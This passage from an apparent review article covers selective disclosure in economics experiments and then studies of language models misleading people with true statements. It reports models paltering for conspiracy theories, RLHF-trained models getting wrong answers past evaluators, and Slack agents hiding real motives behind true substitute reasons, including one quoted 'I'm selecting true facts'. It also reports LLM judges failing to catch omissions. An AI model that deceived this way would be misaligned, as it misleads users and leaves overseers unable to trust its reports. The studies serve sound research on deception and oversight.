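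All these advisers could exaggerate, whereas a sender who can't lie can only become more selective. In the experiment by Farina and colleagues, most senders with many balls already showed their best ones, so they would have had less room to become more selective if their motive had been disclosed.

### Banning vague statements

Regulators can also limit how senders present what they disclose. Deversi and colleagues had 158 participants in Munich play 15 rounds of a disclosure game with numbers from 0 to 5, giving feedback after each round. In one version, senders could name any range containing the true number. In the other, they had to state the exact number or stay silent.

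Senders used vagueness much as the theory predicts. Those with a 3 most often wrote "between 3 and 5", those with a 2 learned to write "between 2 and 5", and those with a 1 usually stayed silent. Receivers' guesses clustered at the skeptical answer (the bottom of the range) and the naive one (the middle). Deversi and colleagues classified 43% of receivers as naive because they gave the naive answer in at least 15% of the rounds in which the sender didn't state an exact number.

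Requiring exact numbers led fewer senders to disclose anything (52%, down from 75%), so receivers faced silence more often. The table shows how the rule changed receivers' average error, and asterisks mark statistically significant changes. The last column includes only the 70% of rounds in which the sender did what the theory predicts.

| Receivers | Change in error, all rounds | Change in error, predicted sender behavior |
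|---|---|---|
| All | −0.06 | −0.16* |
| Naive | −0.25* | −0.23* |
| Others | +0.14 | +0.03 |

Naive receivers gained from the ban, and there is no clear evidence that the others lost. The gain for receivers as a whole is less certain, because it was significant only after Deversi and colleagues excluded senders who behaved unexpectedly, a restriction they chose after seeing the results. Much of the difference comes from 12 rounds, 11 of them in the exact-number version, in which a sender with a 5 stayed silent, leading to very large errors. Professional marketers would rarely make that mistake, so the restricted comparison may be closer to real markets.

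Receivers became more skeptical with practice in both versions but still overestimated senders in the last five rounds.

Some organizations already restrict vague claims. The German product tester Stiftung Warentest gives products an exact mark and a category such as "very good", and companies may not advertise the category without the mark. Deversi and colleagues point out that a ban on vagueness is easier to enforce than a ban on silence. A regulator can easily see that "top 30" is vague, but may struggle to find out whether a silent company had anything to disclose.

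### Compulsory disclosure in markets

Requiring senders to reveal the fact itself removes the need for inference, at least when a single number contains all the relevant information. When senders choose from a large pool of evidence, requiring them to show a certain amount does little, and tests also need to be registered in advance. Salad dressings sold before the American labeling law show how much shoppers would otherwise have to infer. According to Mathios's 2000 study, nearly all low-fat dressings and about 60% of medium-fat dressings stated their fat content. For high-fat dressings, Montero and Sheth cite the study's figure as about 9%, while Sah and Read give 20%. If the three groups were equally common, between 67% and 70% of unlabeled dressings would have been high in fat. A naive shopper would have estimated a third, and one who followed the unraveling argument would have estimated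 100%.

Deversi and colleagues cite theoretical work in which requiring companies to disclose information discourages them from acquiring it. This is less of a problem when public inspectors collect the information, as they do for restaurant hygiene.

Los Angeles County introduced hygiene grade cards for restaurants in January 1998. Posting was compulsory in areas the county governed directly and voluntary in most cities until each adopted its own rule. Jin and Leslie's 2003 study reported that inspection scores rose by about 5%, that restaurants with an A gained about 5% in revenue, and that hospitalizations for food-borne illness fell by 20% relative to the rest of California. The estimated fall in hospitalizations was about the same whether posting was compulsory or voluntary, which may suggest that voluntary disclosure worked nearly as well.

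Ho, Ashwood and Handan-Nader (2019), in *New Evidence on Information Disclosure through Restaurant Hygiene Grading*, found that officials or commentators cited the result in 61% of the policy debates they identified about adopting restaurant grades. But when they extended the hospitalization data back to 1983, they found that hospitalizations had started falling before the cards were introduced. The largest salmonella outbreak in the state's history had hit Southern California and peaked in 1994, so the original data, which began in 1995, captured only the decline. They also found a similar apparent effect when they applied the original method to other Southern California counties, which had not changed their grading rules.

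Jin and Leslie (2019), in a reply, stood by their finding that hospitalizations for foodborne illness fell in Los Angeles relative to the rest of California. They acknowledged that the fall was clear only in comparison with the center and north of the state, and suggested that the grade cards might also have affected neighboring counties. Handan-Nader and Ho (2019), in *Did Restaurant Hygiene Grading in Los Angeles Immediately Reduce Foodborne Illness*, find this implausible because hospitalizations fell across the region as soon as grading began, although inspectors needed months to reach the more than 20,000 restaurants in Los Angeles. The outbreak is a better explanation, because investigators traced it mainly to one large egg ranch that supplied the region, and egg producers then had to adopt stricter safety measures.

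Ho and colleagues did not re-examine the findings on inspection scores and revenue, so those findings remain evidence that the cards changed how restaurants and diners behaved. The changes are harder to attribute to disclosure alone, because media attention, political pressure and food-safety education accompanied the cards.

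## Experiments in which AI systems mislead people with true statements

The senders in the laboratory games chose from a few numbers or colored balls, whereas a large language model can draw on far more evidence about almost any subject and also chooses the wording. Unlike a sender in a verifiable disclosure game, it can also lie, so researchers who want to know how much true statements alone mislead people have to instruct the model to be truthful and then check whether it was.

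### Arguing for conspiracy theories

*AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained* (Costello, Pelrine and colleagues, 2026) reports four studies with a total of 3,996 American participants. In one of the studies, an AI system misled people with true statements. People named a conspiracy theory they were unsure about and rated their confidence in it from 0 to 100, and only those with ratings between 25 and 75 took part. They then discussed the theory by text with a model instructed to argue for or against it, and rated their confidence again.

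The first three studies used GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, and half of the conversations lasted less than six minutes. The instructions allowed the model to invent evidence in the first two studies but required it to persuade using only accurate arguments in the third.

| Version of GPT-4o | Participants | Change in belief when it argued for the theory | Change in belief when it argued against | False claims when it argued for the theory |
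|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safeguards removed, could invent evidence | 1,092 | +13.6 | −12.1 | 26.5% |
| Standard, could invent evidence | 814 | +11.9 | −12.9 | 22.8% |
| Standard, true claims only | 818 | +4.6 | −11.0 | 5.9% |

When the model could lie, arguing for the theories raised belief in them about as much as arguing against them lowered it. The truth rule cut the increase by more than half but had little effect on the decrease. An automated check rated 91% of the theories false and 2% true, so raising people's belief in a theory almost always made that belief less accurate.

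Costello and colleagues measured truthfulness by using one AI model to split the conversations into factual claims and another, with web access, to score each claim from 0 (false) to 100 (true). They counted scores below 40 as false. With about 12 relevant claims per conversation, the truth-bound model still made roughly seven false claims in every ten conversations, so the third study does not test selection alone. But belief also rose by 5.1 points in the most accurate quarter of its conversations. The model emphasized suggestive facts and left out the context that would have explained them, which Costello and colleagues call paltering, or using true statements to create a false impression.

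The 4.6-point average also includes refusals. In 15% of conversations, the truth-bound model did not try to argue for the theory and often argued against it. Belief fell by 14.4 points in those conversations, so it must have risen by about 8 points in the rest. Costello and colleagues estimate that when the truth-bound model did try to persuade, its effect was 64% as large as when it could lie. The comparison is imperfect because the model may have refused mostly when there was little true evidence for a theory.

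After the conversation, participants who had heard the case for a theory read that the AI might have lied to them. They then talked to a second copy of GPT-4o, which rebutted the false claims. Belief fell by 19.2 points in the first study and 15.4 in the second, leaving people 5.8 and 3.2 points below where they had started. These figures come from the versions that could lie. A rebuttal of false claims has less to correct when a model misleads by leaving things out and the claims it makes are true. The correction also came immediately, from a model that could read the whole conversation and the first model's instructions, and few readers get that kind of help.

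The fourth study tested newer models, all allowed to invent evidence. Claude Opus 4.6 raised belief by 23.2 points, Grok 4 by 20.9 and Gemini 3 Pro by 16.1. GPT-5.2 mostly argued against the theories despite its instructions, and lowered belief by 14.0 points. Claude had the largest effect although 41% of its claims were false, compared with 89% of Gemini's. The study did not test these models with only true claims, and the third study's result may understate how persuasive they can be under that restriction. People whose belief in a theory increased were not much more willing to post in its favor on social media.

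### Training on human approval

The models in these studies argued for conspiracy theories because they were instructed to. A model might also learn to mislead people without being instructed to if its training rewards answers that look right. Developers commonly use reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in which a separate reward model learns to predict which answers people approve of, and the model being trained is rewarded for producing such answers.

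In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) trained two small models. One answered questions about long passages and argued for its answers. The other wrote programs and was rewarded when they passed their two simplest tests, a stand-in for how people check code. Evaluators had three minutes to judge an answer, with the passage in front of them, or ten minutes to judge a program, which they could run. Training made the models barely more accurate, but the evaluators accepted many more wrong answers.

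| Task | Wrong answers accepted before training | Wrong answers accepted after training |
|---|---|---|
| Passage questions, reward model built for the task | 41% | 65% |
| Passage questions, reward model built from Chatbot Arena votes | 47% | 70% |
| Programs | 30% | 48% |

Some of the arguments that fooled evaluators used fabricated evidence, and others used cherry-picked evidence. In one case, the trained model defended a wrong answer about open-access journals with invented statistics, which the evaluator cited as a reason to agree. In another, the model was asked whether the Belphins, characters in a story, were robots or aliens. It chose the wrong answer, aliens, and supported it with passages from the story. An evaluator who searched the text could catch the invented statistics but would find the Belphin passages there. Wen and colleagues present these cases as examples and don't count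 how often each kind occurred, so their results don't show how much of the increase came from true but selected evidence.

Chandna, Fluri and Carroll later found serious faults in the training, which they report in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF'*. The code cut each passage to 482 tokens (pieces of text about the length of a short word), though the average passage has about 5,000, as they explain in *Do language models really learn to mislead humans via RLHF*. In most cases the model could not have known the right answer. The reward model saw none of the passage, so it could reward an argument only for sounding right. Given these faults, it is unsurprising that the model invented quotations.

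When Chandna and colleagues supplied the full text, switched to a model that could read it and had it reason step by step, accuracy rose along with the reward. They repeated only one of the three setups and none of the tests with people. Wen and colleagues replied that many developers shorten texts in training, and that withholding the passage from the reward model imitated human reviewers who lack time to check. Wen and colleagues' data still show that evaluators under time pressure accept more wrong answers from a model that has become better at sounding right, but they are weak evidence that ordinary training produces such a model.

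### Wording instead of omission

A goal in the instructions, such as raising a university's enrollment, puts milder pressure on a model than training does. In *JANUS*, Giannouris, Kabir and Ananiadou (2026) gave 12 model configurations 160 scenarios, each with three facts in favor of a decision and three against it. Each model summarized the facts once under neutral instructions and once on behalf of an institution with a goal.

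The models almost never dropped unfavorable facts to serve the goal. The largest shift in what they included was equivalent to about one fact in every eleven summaries. They changed the wording much more, for example by describing a cost of up to $8,900 as "just $8,900". On a scale where each mention of a fact counts as +1 if its wording favors the goal and −1 if its wording works against the goal, the average rose by 0.15 to 0.30. Favorable facts also tended to move nearer the top of the summaries.

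Skepticism about omissions would not help a reader of these summaries, since they include all the facts. But Giannouris and colleagues measured only the models' text, so it is unclear whether the wording would change anyone's decision. The models also had little reason to leave out any facts, since there were only six.

### Agents that give a true reason instead of the real one

*Trilemma* (Taraz, Kumar and Abdelnabi, 2026) simulated AI agents dividing up a team's work on employees' behalf on the messaging platform Slack. Two employees, Alice and Carol, had each told colleagues in confidence that they would not work with Bob because he had harassed women at the company, but one of them had to join his project. Their agents could read the private messages but had instructions not to reveal them, and another agent kept asking for reasons. An agent could lie, reveal the secret, refuse to explain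 or give up the preferred project.

Across seven open-weight models (ones anyone can download), 135 of 140 agents tried to keep their employee away from Bob. Of these, 66 (49%) gave a true consideration as if it were the real reason and made no false claims. Another 41 (30%) made at least one false claim, and 28 (21%) did neither, mostly by declining to explain. One agent gave a typical substitute reason, writing that Alice had already worked on two projects like Bob's and wanted to try something different. But Alice had told a colleague that she preferred Bob's kind of project and was unprepared for the other one.

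In one case, the model qwen3.8-flash reasoned before posting, "I'm not fabricating facts; I'm selecting true facts." Taraz and colleagues chose this excerpt as an illustration, so it doesn't show how common such reasoning is. They also used an AI judge to classify the reasoning of all 66 agents counted as giving a substitute reason. In 32 cases, the agent doubted the honesty of its message and then argued the doubt away, and in 18 it never raised a doubt. A substitute reason counted only if the agent's reasoning showed that it wasn't the real one, so 66 may be an undercount.

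Instructing the agents never to lie made no clear difference. In a version with stricter confidentiality rules, the number making false claims fell from 30 to 28 out of 100 with the instruction, and the number giving substitute reasons rose from 34 to 38.

Agents can also create the true fact they use to mislead. In another version, Bob was free only at 4 p.m., and a colleague asked Alice for help then. GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model, accepted the colleague's request and then cited the appointment as a fixed obstacle in 8 of 10 runs. When Alice had no objection to Bob, agents usually offered to move the appointment.

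These counts come from one scenario, designed to put honest agents at a disadvantage, and the two agents in each run influenced each other. The agents were writing to other agents, so nobody knows whether their reasons would have convinced people. They often failed within the simulation, where only 16 of 70 runs ended with both projects staffed.

Models that are allowed to lie rarely mislead people with true statements alone. In *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026) had language models, and in one experiment people, argue for assigned answers to reasoning questions. Only 51 of 3,563 conversations contained misleading statements but no false ones. That count is uncertain because two human raters agreed poorly on which statements were misleading (0.36 on a scale where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement).

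### How these readers differ from real overseers

People who supervise AI systems may know the subject, have the system's records and work with it for months. The participants in these studies had few of those advantages.

| Study | Readers | Time | Material they could check | Contact with the system |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conspiracy theories | Adults recruited online, unsure about the theory | Median of 5 to 10 minutes | None supplied | One conversation, then a correction |
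| Passage questions | 35 people, mostly teachers, writers, editors and students | 3 minutes | The full passage | Separate answers, source model hidden |
| Programs | 10 students with Python experience | 10 minutes | The program, which they could test | Separate programs, source model hidden |
| Reasoning questions | Mostly undergraduates and online participants | Up to 5 minutes per question | No outside sources allowed | Five conversations |

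None of these studies tested professional reviewers, such as auditors or security engineers, on the kind of work they normally do. The student programmers come closest. After training made the programs more misleading, the students spent slightly longer on each one and wrote slightly more tests, but still made more mistakes.

Knowing the subject should help people resist being misled, though perhaps less than one would hope. Jones and colleagues estimate that a model could talk 82% of people who were 50% confident in a correct answer out of it, and 60% of those who were 90% confident. Costello and colleagues chose people without firm views, so their results may overstate the effect on experts. They also found that frequent users of AI were harder to persuade and that people who trusted AI were easier to persuade.

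Access to records matters more for detecting selected truths than for detecting lies, because a selected truth contains no error to find. The judge in the Slack simulation could identify substitute reasons because it saw the private messages and the agent's reasoning, while the colleagues saw only the public explanation. An overseer with the same records could do the same, but searching the reasoning for an admission of deceit would miss many cases, since agents often concluded that their messages were honest.

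Repeated contact with an AI system helps people only if they find out when it was wrong. In one experiment by Jones and colleagues, a model gave four pieces of advice, either all right or all wrong, and then argued for a wrong answer. When participants learned the correct answer after each conversation, 67% accepted the final wrong answer if the model's earlier advice had been right, and 21% did if it had been wrong. Without feedback, the figures were 38% and 48%, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Receivers in Jin and colleagues' work also needed prompt feedback to learn what silence meant.

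In another experiment, people struggled to tell why a model was wrong, even with feedback. The model advising them had been instructed to argue for the wrong answers. Participants whose advisor had been wrong four times in a row rated honest error and deliberate deception as almost equally likely, at 5.7 and 5.9 on a seven-point scale.

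## Language models as judges of selected evidence

Developers often use one language model to check another's work. A hospital might have an LLM judge compare a doctor's AI-written notes with a transcript of the consultation, or a company might have one grade its chatbot's answers. The judge is then a receiver, because another party chose what it sees, as in the debates and consultancies that Khan and colleagues studied.

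To avoid being misled, a judge has to notice that something is missing, infer why, and lower its verdict accordingly. People can fail at any of these steps. Many of Enke's participants forgot the hidden numbers, while Jin and colleagues' receivers saw the blank message but read it too generously. Researchers have tested language models mostly on noticing omissions and reaching verdicts, and much less on inferring a sender's reasons.

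### Noticing what is missing

*AbsenceBench* (Fu, Shrivastava and colleagues, 2025) gave 14 language models a complete text and a copy with about a tenth of its lines removed, and asked which lines were missing. The texts were poems, number sequences and changes to computer code. An ordinary file-comparison program could do this perfectly. The paper scored the answers by F1, which reaches 100 only if a model lists every missing line and nothing else. The best model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, averaged 71, and GPT-4o averaged 42. No model scored above 40 on the code changes.

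Models found added lines much more easily than removed ones. When the researchers inserted lines from Harry Potter, the three models they tested scored about 99 on poems and at least 86 on code. Their scores on removed lines were 57% lower on average. Part of the difference may be because a line from Harry Potter stands out in a poem, while a missing line leaves the rest looking normal. Fu and colleagues also suggest that missing lines are harder to find because language models work by attending to particular pieces of text, and a gap gives them nothing to attend to. Marking each gap with a placeholder raised scores by 36% on average, much as explicit labels helped people notice missing ratings in Sah and Read's experiments.

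These models are now well behind the best available. Newer ones have improved at a related task but not mastered it. *Judging Is Not Enumerating* (2026) compared how well models judge whether a given answer is acceptable with how well they list all the acceptable answers. With reasoning turned off, GPT-5.1 and Claude Opus 4.8 scored between 0.93 and 0.96 on judging. On one type of problem, GPT-5.1 scored 0.26 lower on listing than on judging, and Claude scored 0.08 lower. On programming problems, both still scored much lower on listing.

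In practice, judges rarely have a perfect copy to compare with. Fox, Markham and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence*, tested a more realistic case, in which the judge reads the transcript of a medical consultation and a note summarizing it. They removed, added or altered one fact in accurate notes, then measured how often a judge scored the flawed note below the original. Guessing would achieve 50%. Eight versions of the judge, all built on one GPT model, scored the flawed note lower for 79% to 94% of the notes with an added or altered fact, but for only 50% to 63% of those with a missing fact. A judge using a Gemini model also did worse on missing facts.

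Human reviewers miss omissions too, but perhaps not more often than they miss other errors. Fox and colleagues cite an experiment in which doctors checking AI-drafted messages caught between a quarter and a third of both omissions and factual errors. The task was different, so the comparison is rough.

The omissions in these notes were not strategic. A sender who wanted to mislead could pick omissions that are especially hard to spot, so the results may understate the problem.

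### What the judge can see

A judge that sees only a report cannot discover what the report leaves out. Kumar, Pothuneedi and Bandak (2026), in *The Anatomy of a Blind Spot*, asked three judges to find unsupported claims, with and without the documents that the claims should rest on. They measured balanced accuracy, which averages the share of faulty items a judge flags and the share of sound items it leaves alone, so guessing scores 0.5. The judges scored 0.565 to 0.587 without the source and 0.775 to 0.795 with it. Every judge with the source beat every judge without it, even though the most expensive judge cost 10 to 17 times as much as the cheapest.

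In one example, a user asked what it costs to add a second floor to a house. The system replied that the passages it had found did not allow an estimate. A judge given only this answer found nothing wrong with it in three attempts. When the judge was also given the passages, it pointed out that one of them gave a price range.

In another test, the judges found 98% as many errors with the most relevant 11% of the source as with the full text. Shortening the source this way works well for finding false claims, because the relevant passages are those closest to what the answer states. It could fail for omissions, because the shortened source may drop the passages that the answer ignores.

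Missing information can also make a judge's feedback harmful. In a test of following instructions, Kumar and colleagues had a system revise its answers using feedback from a judge that had not seen the instructions. The share of requirements the system met fell from 84% to 70%. When they only told the system to revise, the share rose to 87%.

Even a judge with the right documents can err if it also sees an incomplete record. Shah, Kakade and Patel (2026), in *What Do LLM Judges Actually Verify?*, asked judges to catch answers that cited outdated internet standards. The judges saw the titles, dates and abstracts of the old and new documents and, in most conditions, a line from a record of which documents had replaced which. With a correct record, they caught nearly every outdated citation. The researchers then deleted half of the 48 replacements from the record, so that it listed 24 outdated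 documents as still in force.

| Judge | Caught from the texts alone | Caught with the incomplete record |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 23 of 24 | 1 of 24 |
| GPT-5.5 | 23 of 24 | 9 of 24 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 17 of 24 | 9 of 24 |
| Gemma 4 26B | 13 of 24 | 0 of 24 |

The judges also made fewer catches when the record truthfully read "no replacement recorded." A naive receiver would learn nothing from this entry and rely on the texts. These judges instead treated it as evidence that the document was current and gave it more weight than the texts. That would have been reasonable if the record had been complete, but they wrongly assumed it was. This is the opposite of the mistake made by a receiver who assumes that a silent sender might know nothing.

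### Inferring the sender's reasons

A judge that notices missing evidence still has to decide whether the sender had something to hide. Some evidence suggests that language models judge motives too charitably. In *Large language models underrepresent malice and overreport virtue* (2026), models rated a whistleblower as less self-interested and less intent on harm than people did. A judge with the same tendency might accept innocent explanations for an omission too readily, but the experiments did not involve withheld evidence.

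Nobody seems to have published a test of language models as receivers in the five-number game, or in a game where the sender shows the best of several signals. The closest study is *Verification Required*, in which Mahmud, Bagdasarian and Zilberstein (2026) had language models play a game called MixTalk against each other. The sender represents a job applicant, a patient making an insurance claim or someone selling a used car. It knows 12 or 24 facts about its case, each rated from 0 to 4, and chooses which to mention and what ratings to state. Half of the facts are verifiable, and the receiver can pay to check a few of these before estimating the rating of every fact, including those the sender left out. If a reliable check exposes a lie, the sender loses its whole reward for persuasion.

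Mahmud and colleagues tested five models as both senders and receivers, including GPT-5-mini, Grok 4.1 Fast and Kimi K2 Thinking. Skill in one role did not imply skill in the other. Kimi was among the strongest senders but the second-weakest receiver, and Gemini 3 Flash was the strongest receiver but a weak sender.

Senders often left facts out, omitting between 50% and 77% of them, weighted by importance, in the 24-fact version. Mahmud and colleagues measured how far below its normal average each receiver placed the omitted facts. A naive receiver would place them at that average and score zero. The five receivers scored between 0.03 and 0.10 in the 12-fact version, while Kimi, Gemini and GPT-4.1-mini scored between −0.02 and zero in the 24-fact version.

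Naivete may explain these scores, but the game's design offers other explanations. Receivers were instructed to assume a fact had its normal value if they had no relevant information. Senders paid for each claim, which gave them an innocent reason to omit some facts, and they benefited when receivers estimated certain facts accurately. The researchers did not calculate what a correct receiver would have inferred, so we cannot tell from the scores how far receivers were misled.

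Mahmud and colleagues also ran a version closer to verifiable disclosure, in which the receiver saw the true value of any fact the sender revealed. Grok, as the sender, mostly stopped inventing facts and revealed only the favorable ones. GPT-5-mini, as the receiver, made its most accurate estimates in this version and its least accurate when the sender could lie freely. It was also least pessimistic about omitted facts when senders could not lie, although by the unraveling argument receivers should be most suspicious of silence in that case.

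Researchers can also instruct models to imitate particular kinds of receiver. *Using Cognitive Models to Improve Language Model Simulation of Human Persuasion Games* (Cheng, Shen and colleagues, 2026) based a courtroom game on trial records from London's Old Bailey. A model playing the court saw the evidence in three installments and estimated the defendant's guilt. Some instructions included equations for updating beliefs. One equation mixes the correct belief with a reference belief, and it matches the formula for a cursed receiver if the reference is the prior.

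Large models followed such equations fairly well from instructions alone. Small models did not, although training reduced their errors by 26.5% on settings outside the training data. A model could therefore probably play a receiver with a chosen χ in a disclosure experiment. But the court in this game eventually saw all the evidence, so the results don't show how models interpret missing evidence.

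### Reaching a verdict

Language-model judges sometimes identify evidence as inconclusive and still give a definite answer. *Cherry-pick Override* (Xu, 2026) tested this with fact-checking questions. A judge could answer that the evidence supported a claim, refuted it, conflicted or was insufficient. The instructions described the "conflicting" label in detail, gave three examples and told the judge not to pick a side when it applied. On 150 claims with conflicting evidence, four judges still picked a side between 21% and 48% of the time. They did so about as often when the evidence was insufficient.

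Xu then asked the judges, in a new conversation, whether the evidence pointed both ways. For the two judges whose answers were reliable enough to analyze, the answers indicated a conflict in about two thirds of the cases where they had wrongly picked a side, compared with less than 12% of the cases where a definite verdict was right. Much of their problem was therefore that they recognized the conflict but did not use it in the verdict.

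Some of these errors are debatable. One claim was that face masks cause hypoxia, a shortage of oxygen. The evidence refuted it for healthy people but raised a concern about patients with lung disease wearing N-95 masks for long periods. Three judges voting together answered "refuted" with 96% confidence, an answer many readers would find reasonable. Xu did not have the dataset's "conflicting" labels independently checked.

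When the three judges voted, 19% of the conflicting claims still got a one-sided verdict. Filtering out low-confidence verdicts also left many errors, as did asking judges to break the question into parts.

Evidence that someone has selected to favor one side may show no visible conflict. Usman (2026), in *Counterfactual Evidence Audits Predict LLM-Agent Susceptibility to Ranked Context*, drew such selections from 100 short posts that a language model had written about remote work. Two small models each read 50 posts and then recommended a policy to a company. After reading a balanced set or one that favored remote work, Llama 3.2-3B always recommended working mainly from home. After reading 40 posts for the office and ten neutral ones, it recommended a mix of home and office in 34 of 50 runs. Gemma 4 always recommended the mix, whichever set it read.

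Usman then gave seven open-weight models 45 documents and asked for six related decisions, each scored from 0 (office) to 2 (remote). The average decision differed by 0.11 to 1.02 points, depending on the model, between selections favoring opposite sides. Three versions of GPT-5.6 running in Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, showed no statistically significant shift, but their largest shift was 0.40 and the study was too small to rule out moderate effects.

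These shifts alone do not show that the models were misled, because there was no correct policy to compare with, and a reader with no other information may reasonably be swayed by the arguments it is given. The models also read a fixed set of documents, with no sender whose motives they could consider.

### Tested fixes

Fox and colleagues got their best results by having the judge list the facts in the transcript and look for each one in the note, because a question such as "Is anything missing?" doesn't give it specific facts to check. They did this in separate steps and also in a single prompt that allowed more reasoning. The table compares both versions with simpler judges.

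| Method | Notes with an omission flagged | Complete notes wrongly flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Score from 0 to 10, combined over eight attempts | 8.3% | 6.5% |
| Yes or no, combined over eight attempts | 42.3% | 32.1% |
| A judge already in use, told to report omissions | 25.6% | 12.1% |
| List facts and check each, in separate steps | 24.6% | 2.7% |
| List facts and check each, in one prompt | 36.9% | 6.2% |

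Listing facts made the flags much more trustworthy, but even the best method missed almost two thirds of the omissions. Fox and colleagues chose the cutoffs for the last two methods after seeing the results, so these figures may be slightly too favorable. An automated search for better prompts did not help when the judge had no room to reason.

A judge that lists facts also needs to know which of them matter, because a good summary leaves most things out. Two leading models asked to grade the importance of the same medical details agreed barely more often than chance. Agreement was much higher in a test with written grading rules. *OmitEHR* (Lin, 2026) instead trained a detector on summaries that clinicians wrote before language models were common. The detector learned to predict which parts of a patient's record clinicians usually include, and did so better than a language model working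 from instructions. What it learned may not apply to a sender who omits something that clinicians rarely have to mention.

Another approach is to tell the judge how someone chose the evidence. Shah and colleagues either warned judges that the record of replacements was incomplete or called it an unverified note. Gemini, GPT-5.5 and Claude then caught most of the outdated citations they had missed, although Claude's improvement was not statistically significant. Gemma recovered at most 5 of the 13 it had lost. The judges also went back to wrongly flagging some documents that newer ones had only updated, all with titles nearly identical to the newer document's.

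Usman warned the seven models that an untrusted system had selected the documents and might have overrepresented one side, but this did not reliably reduce the effect of the selection. The gap between the models' decisions after seeing opposite selections shrank by only 0.025 points on average, from about 0.60, and the change was not significant.

When warned, Shah and colleagues' judges could ignore the record and go back to the texts, which contained the answer. Usman's models were also warned, but they had only the selected documents, and the warning did not mention what the system had left out or which side it favored. The people in López-Pérez and colleagues' experiment likewise needed the exact selection rule, not just a warning. Nobody seems to have tested whether a precise rule, such as "these are the best three of 50 results," would help a language model as much.
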